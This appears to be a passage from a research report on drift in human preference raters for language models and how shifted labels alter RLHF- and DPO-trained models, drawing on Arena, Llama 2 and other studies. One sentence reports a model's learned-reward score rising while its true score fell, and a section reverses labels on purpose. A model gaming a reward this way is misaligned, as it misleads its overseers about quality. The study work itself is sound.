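Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter, but cuts the binary contract's shortfall only to a little under half. No type of contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

The result assumes that raters weigh the effort of being careful against the pay. Hata and colleagues' crowdworkers didn't quite behave this way, since they stayed accurate even when they knew that less accurate work would be accepted. Any payment scheme also rewards whatever the company measures. If the monitoring score is agreement with one reviewer, a linear contract will pay raters more the closer their judgments get to that reviewer's taste.

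## Do raters of language model outputs drift differently?

An examiner who scores an essay has to remember how good a 4 should be. Someone who compares two chatbot answers doesn't need to remember a standard, because both answers are on the screen. This protects the comparison from some kinds of drift.

Suppose a rater cares about length and accuracy. At time t, they value answer y at

r(y, t) = w₁(t)x₁(y) + w₂(t)x₂(y) − β(t),

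where x₁ is the answer's length, x₂ is its accuracy, w₁ and w₂ are the weights the rater gives them, and β is the rater's severity. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(w₁(t)[x₁(A) − x₁(B)] + w₂(t)[x₂(A) − x₂(B)]).

Severity cancels, as it did in the basic formula, but the weights remain and can change with time.

Suppose A is two units longer and B is one unit more accurate. With weights of 0.5 for length and 0.6 for accuracy, A leads by 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the rater chooses A 60% of the time. If the weights change to 0.2 and 0.9, A trails by 0.5 and the rater chooses it only 38% of the time. A loss of discrimination shrinks both weights by the same factor. The last column of the table shows an easier pair, where A is two units longer and one unit more accurate.

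| Change in the rater | A chosen when B is more accurate | A chosen when A is better on both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 83% |
| Stricter about everything | 60% | 83% |
| Half the discrimination | 55% | 69% |
| Cares more about accuracy | 38% | 79% |

Ratings of the easier pair barely change when raters' priorities shift, so organisers who want to detect such a shift need some pairs in which the criteria conflict.

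A rater's severity cancels out only if it applies equally to both answers. A rater who becomes stricter only about rudeness will mark down a rude answer more than a polite one, which changes the weight on rudeness in the formula.

Many preference projects also ask for absolute judgments, which, unlike comparisons, depend on how severe the rater is. When Meta collected safety comparisons for Llama 2, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. They called both answers safe in 47% of pairs, neither in 35%, and only the preferred one in 18%. A stricter rater could call fewer answers safe, which would change these figures, while still preferring the same answer in every pair.

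Raters' severity can also affect which comparisons stay in a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) removed every sample from its public dataset that at least one rater had marked "Neither response is valid". If raters become stricter, this rule will remove more weak pairs, and the reward model will learn from a different set of comparisons.

Comparisons between groups of items have similar protection from drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out that when items come in random order, drift shifts the rate of a label in every group alike. Drift therefore affects the difference between two groups less than it affects either group's rate.

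### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that vendors had promised not to alter. The voters were members of the public, not paid raters, but their task was much the same.

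For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The choices between models were much steadier. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). Rising severity would produce this pattern. Suppose a voter accepts answers worth at least 60 out of 100 and sees two worth 70 and 65. They vote for the first. A year later they accept only answers worth at least 75, so they vote "both are bad" on the same pair, although they would still pick the first if they had to choose.

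The rise also appeared among the same voters over time, so a change in who votes doesn't explain it. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and it rose by 2.30 when the same identifier judged the same pair of models again. But the identifiers come from network addresses, so a whole office may share one, and one person may have several.

Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter. The share of first recorded votes that were "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. Practice at voting can't have made true newcomers stricter, so Chen and colleagues suggest that people set their standards by the AI they have used elsewhere. Calendar time seems to have mattered more here than the number of items judged. Some apparent newcomers may have been regular voters with a new network address, which would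 exaggerate the difference between early and late arrivals.

Voters' standards also seem to change slowly. Voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong pair of models, so the change isn't the contrast effect that researchers have found in some rating tasks.

Voters might have become harsher because they started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues controlled for each prompt's language, content and difficulty, and the rise in harshness remained, even on easy English prompts. But the voting log contains no prompt text, and the difficulty tags are so broad that prompts with the same tags can differ a lot. Hidden repeats would have ruled this explanation out, but Arena's voters choose their own prompts.

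The steady choices are good evidence against a large drop in voters' ability to tell stronger models from weaker ones, which would have pulled the stronger model's share towards 50%. They are weaker evidence that voters' priorities stayed the same. If voters came to care less about length and more about accuracy, some strong models would gain and others would lose, and the average could stay flat.

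Rising standards can hide progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of all battles at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone who tracked only that label would have concluded that the models hadn't improved.

The shift was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for most of it. They estimated each month's change from votes on other models, which cut the average trend in a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping some old pairs of answers in the queue.

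### Fourteen weeks of Llama 2 comparisons

Data from paid raters seldom allow such a clean comparison. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first week to 249,356 in the last. According to Meta, raters worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task. But Meta also kept adding raters, so batch size doesn't show how much any one person sped up.

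Over the 14 weeks, raters became much more likely to say that the better answer was "negligibly better" or that they were unsure, and they chose "significantly better" less often. This would happen if raters were getting worse at telling answers apart, but also if their judgment stayed the same and the answers improved. In the Bradley-Terry formula, halving a rater's weights has exactly the same effect as halving the differences between the answers.

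Meta attributed the change to its improving models, which is plausible because it drew new answers from the latest versions. It also changed the raters' instructions, asking for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The raters' tenure increased at the same time, so comparing the batches can't isolate its effect. Showing raters some first-week pairs again in the fourteenth week, without telling them, would have helped to separate it from the other changes.

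### How often do raters contradict themselves?

People often reverse their choices between chatbot answers within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with a rate of 73.9% when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

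With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The observed rate is still close to the 74.2% that Abercrombie and colleagues found when crowdworkers relabeled disputed items after two weeks. Comparisons evidently aren't very repeatable, even though a rater's severity cancels out in them.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found more extreme contradictions in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers began with 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then kept only the cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, which left 44.

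The scores in these 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the researchers had already discarded every case with a difference below 15, so the average doesn't show how consistently people usually score identical exchanges.

Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot. They acknowledge that these are interpretations. They relied partly on the content, reasoning that nobody could have a strong view about a greeting. But a rater might mark a greeting down after seeing a series of more helpful answers, and matching the prompt, answer and model doesn't rule that out.

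The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). However, all of these cases came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

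In the paper's simulations, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The simulations compare five-rater panels drawn from the whole group with panels drawn from the more consistent half. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for the more consistent half, but also 11 for the less consistent half, so some verdicts change whichever half supplies the panel.

For each rater, the filter compared the spread of scores within one theme of harm with the spread across random sets of that person's scores. It didn't use repeated ratings, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious requests on the same theme would look inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the filter selected stricter raters.

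None of this is evidence that raters' judgments drift in a particular direction the longer they do the work. The verdicts flipped because different raters were chosen, not because any rater's judgment changed. People did change their scores in the 44 PRISM cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues analysed the size of the changes, not whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

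Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way in which preferences could shift in one direction. They suggest that sustained strain changes a rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions, and that this changes which answers they choose. If s is the rater's state, the probability of preferring answer y to y′ for prompt x is

σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s)).

The recorded preferences are then an average over the states raters were in. A rater's state affects what they value, so its effect doesn't cancel out as the effect of severity does.

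The strain could come from preference work itself, when prompts concern self-harm or abuse, or from content moderation, if a contractor moves people between the two jobs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion, and wait a long time before suggesting anything practical.

Their first prediction is that the preference for unconditional validation rises steadily with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. If raters simply like a warm tone, the preference should stay the same. The other four predictions concern trained models:

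- The validating style should be strongest in answers to distressed or lonely users.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should validate more and redirect less.
- On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models should offer support more often than a standard refusal.

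Outsiders can test most of the predictions about models, but the results would be weak evidence about raters. This is because a company may have deliberately made its chatbot emotionally engaging, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Testing the first prediction would provide much better evidence, but it requires companies' private records.

They have no data on preference raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and even there it shows that people suffered, not that their preferences moved in the predicted direction. The opposite shift seems about as plausible, since raters may tire of soothing answers and come to prefer practical advice.

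Private records might not reveal the cause either, because raters' exposure to distressing prompts increases along with their practice and the feedback they get from reviewers. A company could randomly assign raters to queues with many or few distressing prompts, then give everyone the same test pairs, each with one validating answer and one that moves sooner to advice. If both groups' judgments shifted equally, exposure would be an unlikely cause. The company would also need to limit the harm to raters assigned to the more distressing queue.

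### What raters believe about the model

A rater's choice can also depend on what they think the model is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Participants compared 15 pairs of videos to help improve a self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster driving style, which could go badly wrong if the car executed it poorly, and a slower, safer one.

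Before choosing a driving style, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. People who had seen the crash chose the safer style more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, meaning that if you pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the crash viewer is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person is.

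Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only choices that participants were extremely confident about. The study shows that beliefs can affect comparisons, but its estimate of the effect's size may not hold for ordinary choices and is even less likely to hold for choices between texts. Chatbot raters could show a similar effect. For example, a rater who thinks a model often invents sources may prefer an answer with no citations to one whose citations look convincing.

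People's beliefs about a chatbot change with use. Over successive sessions in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and to feel closer to it. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing emotions in future. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the experiments don't show how long the change lasts.

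These participants were users, whereas paid raters look for faults and read many bad answers, so their trust in the model may fall the longer they do the job. If their trust grows instead, they may stop checking the model's facts and so give accuracy less weight in their ratings. Or they may expect more from the model and call more answers unacceptable, as Arena's voters did.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of what the current model does, so that their beliefs about it stay accurate. Seeing the examples could shift raters' judgments that day, so a company that wants to measure drift should record the date, as it would for a change in the guidelines.

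### How the work differs from older annotation

Comparing chatbot answers differs from most of the older work in several ways that could affect drift or make it harder to measure.

| | Older annotation and examinations | Comparing chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | Common, though weaker for subjective labels | Possible for facts, seldom for taste |
| Length of items | Often an image or a tweet, sometimes an essay | Often long, and sometimes a whole conversation |
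| Items over time | Usually available at the start, so organisers can shuffle them | Change with each version of the model |
| Guidelines | Usually fixed for a round of scoring | May change as the model improves |
| Expertise | Crowdworkers or trained examiners | Anyone from members of the public to specialists |
| Exposure | Mostly the items themselves | Also chatbots the rater uses outside work |
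| Published records | Sometimes each rater's labels in order | Often no stable identity or order |

Whether gold answers make sense depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, or have some authority over how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. Gold answers from the designers suit the first role. When raters represent the public, neither gold answers nor a requirement that raters agree with one another makes much sense.

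The value of long tenure also depends on the raters' role. If they are meant to represent ordinary users, long tenure may be undesirable even when it makes them more careful.

The answers being rated also change, which can look like drift in the raters. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared the answers of models released between 2024 and 2026. Different answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. A company that asks raters to compare two answers from one model may therefore see more near-ties as it updates the model, even if the raters are as discerning as before. If the answers come from two different models, raters may find it easier to tell them apart over time.

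Some raters now have help that earlier annotators lacked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, let its raters use search engines and leading language models, while HelpSteer3 prohibited language model tools. A rater who relies on a chatbot to check facts may start choosing differently when its developer updates it. On hidden repeats, this would look like a change in the rater, although the rater's own standards haven't changed.

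What raters have to learn may depend on their expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and set higher entry requirements for its specialist subsets. A programmer who judges code has less to learn about the subject than a novice and may notice more of the answers' flaws from the start, but still has to learn the guidelines.

### Which data could show the effect of tenure?

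Public preference datasets often lack the records needed to follow one rater over time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean scores of five raters, and that an update added the individual annotations. These show how much people disagreed about an item. To study how ratings change with tenure, an analyst also needs to know which labels came from the same person and in what order. CIFAR-10H, the older image dataset that Mou and colleagues used, records every worker's answers in order, with response times.

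Data cleaning can also remove evidence of drift. For each HelpSteer3 task, the organisers kept the three annotations that agreed most. This rule tends to discard the labels of a rater who drifts alone, but if most raters drift together, it will discard the labels of those who stayed the same. The published labels look consistent in both cases.

Chatbot Arena's log is the most promising public record. It covers about 1.8 million battles and includes an identifier for each voter, the time of each vote and the length of both answers. Chen and colleagues used it to measure severity, but an analyst could also use it to estimate how much weight voters give to length. The analyst would test whether the longer answer's advantage grows or shrinks between a voter's early and late votes on the same pair of unchanged models. Accuracy is harder to study, because the log doesn't include the answers themselves.

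*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a more recent dataset of preferences collected in two waves, from 10 April to 5 May and from 19 September to 7 October 2025. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to study early learning but not months of work. The most active person completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so any change in their choices could come from a change in what they asked.

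An experiment would give a clearer answer than any of these datasets. In one trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people from the same pool talked to one only once during the month. A company could similarly assign some new raters to work every weekday and others to judge only a small set of pairs at the start and end of the month. Both groups would experience the same news and model releases, so a larger change among the daily raters would have to come from the work.

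### Which older findings should carry over?

Raters of chatbot answers will almost certainly speed up at first, as other raters do. Some will also lose attention at times during a session. Having them compare two answers doesn't prevent this, because a rater can pick one without reading either. Feedback from reviewers should influence them at least as much as it influenced raters in older work, since they have fewer right answers to check a reviewer's opinion against.

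Only some of the effects of earlier items should apply when raters choose between two answers. If an excellent pair makes both answers in the next pair look worse, the effect cancels out in the choice between them. The tendency Mathur and colleagues found to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row wouldn't cancel out. A rater who has just chosen the left answer several times may lean towards the right one. If the organizers randomize which answer appears on which side, this adds noise but doesn't favor either model.

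The reassuring evidence about long-serving raters is harder to apply to people who rate language model outputs. Crowdworkers stayed accurate for months on tasks with fairly clear answers, and many examiners could consult a scoring guide with sample essays. A rater choosing between two sound answers with different styles has neither a clear answer nor such a guide. The Arena results also suggest that raters' standards for absolute labels such as "acceptable" can shift faster than most examiners' standards do, at least while the technology is improving quickly.

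It is also unclear whether paid preference raters flag milder answers when harmful ones become rare, as the experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest they might. Boredom over months might lead raters to rely on length and layout. Practice might instead make them better at spotting errors, so that they give accuracy more weight. Either change could leave severity and overall agreement the same, so to detect it a company would have to measure how much weight raters give to accuracy, length and layout.

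## How much does drift change the trained model?

Drift changes a trained model most when raters drift in the same direction. Suppose 100 raters judge the same number of answer pairs, and each rater's rate of choosing the warmer answer shifts by 15 percentage points. If each rate is equally likely to shift up or down, independently of the others, most of the changes cancel out and the average typically moves by only 1.5 points (15/√100). If all 100 raters shift towards warmth, the average moves by the full 15 points, and using 10,000 raters wouldn't reduce that.

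Often only one rater judges each pair, so most of this averaging happens when the reward model fits one set of scores to many similar pairs judged by different people. Averaging works less well when a few people do most of the labeling. With ten raters instead of 100, the typical movement would be 4.7 points.

### From shifted labels to a changed model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate what a shared shift could do at each stage of RLHF. Take a pair of answers in which one validates the user's feelings more than the other. An unaffected rater prefers the validating answer with probability p₀. A fraction f of the labels come from raters whose judgment has shifted, which adds δ to that probability. The average preference in the data is then

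(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 points. A pair that would have split raters evenly would instead split them 53% to 47%.

The reward model converts this preference, p, into a gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 0.12 when p is 53%.

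The last step is to train the language model, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ),

where π_ref is the starting model's probability and r is the score. Adding 0.12 to the score gap therefore multiplies the odds of the validating answer against the other by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, that is about 3.3. A model that would have given the two answers equally often now gives the validating one 77% of the time that it gives either.

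The calculation also works for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that DPO's ideal score gap is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the preference rate in the distorted labels. A rate of 53% again gives a gap of 0.12.

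### What the calculation assumes

Nobody has measured f or δ for preference raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer values for them only as illustrations. The value of λ is also an illustration, although Son and colleagues used 0.1 in their DPO experiments. The result is very sensitive to all three. If 10% of labels shift by 10 points, the odds change by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.3. If the labels shift as in the main example but λ is 0.5, the factor is 1.3.

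The calculation also assumes that the affected raters all shift in the same direction. If half of them came to like validation more and half came to like it less by the same amount, the average wouldn't change.

Another assumption is that the reward model fits this pair exactly. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it can learn the shift only if it can detect what the raters now favor, such as length or comforting phrases. It may then reward those features on prompts where no rater's judgment changed.

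The last step assumes that training reaches the ideal solution, but real training may stop well short of it. Training for longer is also risky. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments in which a model's score from the learned reward model kept rising after its score from a better reward model had started to fall.

The example also starts from a tie, where a small shift makes the most difference. The table applies the same 3-point shift to other pairs, with λ at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

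| Raters who prefer the validating answer | After the shift | Model's use of that answer without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 63% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

In the ideal case, then, drift matters most for close calls, which gold items rarely cover. One example is whether to comfort someone before giving advice.

The shift may also affect only some prompts. A rater's mood probably matters little when one of two answers to a sum is wrong. If a 3-point shift affects 5% of prompts, the average over all prompts moves by only 0.15 points, so a company that tracks overall accuracy could easily miss it.

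### Why shared workplaces make drift harder to detect

Raters in the same office may drift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the design effect, a formula from survey statistics, to show how much information this costs:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ,

where n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. With 200 raters per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 raters who give one label each then carries as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000/20.9).

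Correlation leaves the expected shift at 3 points but makes the estimate much less precise. On a question that splits raters evenly, the typical chance error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. The shift is nearly twice the smaller error but less than half the larger one, so the company would probably mistake it for chance. Any one dataset could also be off by several points in either direction because a few offices happened to move together.

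Hiring more people in the same five offices would hardly help. Even 10,000 raters there would be worth only about 50 independent ones, whereas 1,000 raters spread over 50 offices would be worth about 345. Spreading them out wouldn't remove a shift that affects every office, such as one caused by the prompts. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration.

### Why some effects may be small

There is some evidence that drift does little damage. In the American tests discussed earlier, for example, changes in scoring moved students' results by less than 0.25% of the scale. Park simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays on a six-point scale and estimated how often a statistical model would put an essay in the right category. These are the results when every rater scored the same number of essays:

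| Change between two scoring occasions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters become more lenient | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Six raters become stricter | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Some become stricter and others more lenient | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Average discrimination doubles | 61.9% | 84.3% |

Read in reverse, the last row suggests a loss of about 22 points from halving discrimination and about 2 from the changes in severity. But the changes in severity were smaller. For a typical rater, they moved the cuts between scores by only a quarter of the distance between neighboring levels of quality. The model could also adjust to each rater's new cuts.

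A shared loss of discrimination should do less harm to preference data than these figures suggest. If every rater's discrimination halves, all the score gaps halve but the answers keep their order. In the formula for the ideal model, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling λ, so developers could compensate by halving λ. They would also need roughly four times as many labels to tell close answers apart as well as before.

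Some projects also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model for such labels. The model learns cut points that divide the gap between two answers' scores, much as Park's model divides up essay quality. If raters start to reserve "much better" for larger gaps, the outer cut points can move while the order of the answers stays the same. But the model learns one set of cut points for the whole dataset, so they would be a compromise between the raters' early and late standards.

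Neither kind of change in Park's simulation resembles a change in raters' priorities, because each simulated essay had one true level of quality and raters had no separate criteria to weigh. If people rating chatbot answers all come to care more about accuracy and less about warmth, the ranking of some answers will change, and rescaling the scores can't restore the original ranking.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve their reward model for summaries by dropping raters with low agreement and labels given with low confidence, but neither helped. Perhaps the errors in those labels mostly averaged out, or perhaps cleaner labels helped no more than having fewer labels hurt. Filtering can matter more in other datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on harm for some prompts.

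These filters wouldn't remove a shared change in priorities anyway. Like HelpSteer3's rule, a filter based on agreement would tend to discard the raters who haven't changed. Those who have changed may also be very confident in their new choices. If the company tests its reward model on recent labels from the same people, a model that has learned their new priorities will look accurate.

### What happens when researchers change the labels

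Researchers can measure the damage more directly by altering labels on purpose. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a small language model on a public preference dataset after reversing some of the labels, either at random or by length, to favor shorter answers. The table shows how often the DPO-trained model favored the preferred answer in test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

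| Labels reversed | At random | According to length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Random errors did little harm until they affected 30% of the labels, whereas errors in one direction brought the model close to guessing when they affected 10%. This fits the idea that errors cancel out only when they have no common direction.

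The exact figures are less reliable. Oddly, reversing 10% of labels by length did more damage than reversing 30%, so chance may have played a large part. The size of the effect also depends on the training method, since another method that Cho and colleagues tested lost only about 4 points when 10% of labels were reversed. Unlike drift, the reversals didn't vary with time. They were also larger than the shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, because reversing 10% of labels towards shorter answers can move the average preference by as much as 10 points.

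Son and colleagues made the labeling standard change over time. They assigned 10,000 pairs of answers at random to 100 time steps and had one reward model label the earlier pairs and a second label the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. They trained Llama 2 on all the pairs and tested it against the second reward model's standard.

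When the change was large and late, standard DPO fell up to 20 percentage points behind a version that gives recent labels more weight. In such cases, most of its training labels were out of date. For example, if the switch comes at step 81 and the two reward models disagree on 90% of pairs, 72% of the training labels contradict the later standard.

When the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two versions performed about equally well. Both may still have done worse than they would have with up-to-date labels, so this doesn't show that smaller changes are harmless. In another experiment, the standard changed gradually from helpfulness to safety over the middle third of the time steps, and standard DPO finished more than 10 points behind.

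People who label for a few weeks probably change much less than this. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, for instance, swapping raters' early labels for their later ones changed a model's score by at most 0.015.

Son and colleagues also treated the newest standard as correct, which makes sense if society has changed but not if the raters have grown careless. If the early standard was correct in the example with the switch at step 81, only 18% of the labels are wrong, and giving recent labels more weight would make the model worse.

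Preferences can also change while a system is still learning from its users. *PEARL* (2026) simulated this by gradually inverting the preferences of 75% of users over three rounds of training. The average reward fell sharply under every method tested. After the preferences settled, the reward under the paper's own method recovered from 0.589 to 0.641 because users kept providing new feedback. A model trained once on stored labels can't recover this way because it receives no new feedback.

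### When people's own choices change

Simulated changes may not resemble how real people change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices, over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, and people changed their answers to these about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the choice.

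The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Much of this gap may be unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict someone who answers the same question differently from one day to the next. With a single model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was only 5 points. But this pooled model made more errors for every group, including the most stable people, so the smaller gap doesn't show that pooling protects against drift.

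The timing of the errors is better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four such tests, the models' errors for the least stable people became more common with each further choice. If these people had only been inconsistent at a constant rate, the error rate would have stayed flat, so they had either changed their priorities or become more erratic.

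Over the sessions, even the most stable group came to rely on fewer of the eight facts they saw about each patient and gave more weight to the one that already mattered most to them. This kind of drift, in how people weigh criteria when comparing two options, could do the most harm to preference data. The researchers couldn't tell whether it happened because people were tired or because they had made up their minds about what mattered.

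These changes might partly cancel out in a pooled dataset, because people differ in what matters most to them. One person might give more weight to the years a patient has waited, and another to the years of life a transplant would add. Chatbot raters who simplify their judgments may be less varied. If most of them rely on length or layout because those are quick to check, their changes will add up.

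### How the choice of data weights recent judgments

Developers affect how much drift reaches the model when they choose which labels to use. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta trained its reward model on all the available preference data but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. The answers in those batches came from its best recent models and were more like the answers of the model it was training. Using mainly these batches also gave more weight to the raters' most recent judgments.

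The rater in the earlier example prefers detailed answers in 50% of pairs in the first half of the work and 70% in the second. A reward model trained on all the labels learns a preference of 60%, while DPO on the latest batches learns one of 70%. Meta also used the reward model to pick the best of several answers as training examples, so that stage and DPO could have trained the language model towards different standards.

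Recent labels can have more influence than earlier ones even when developers train on all the labels. The last of the 14 weekly batches for Llama 2 contained about 18% of all the comparisons, compared with 7% if the batches had been equal. This extra weight would have helped the model if the raters had become better at spotting factual errors by then, but harmed it if they had grown tired of friendly answers or learned a reviewer's taste.
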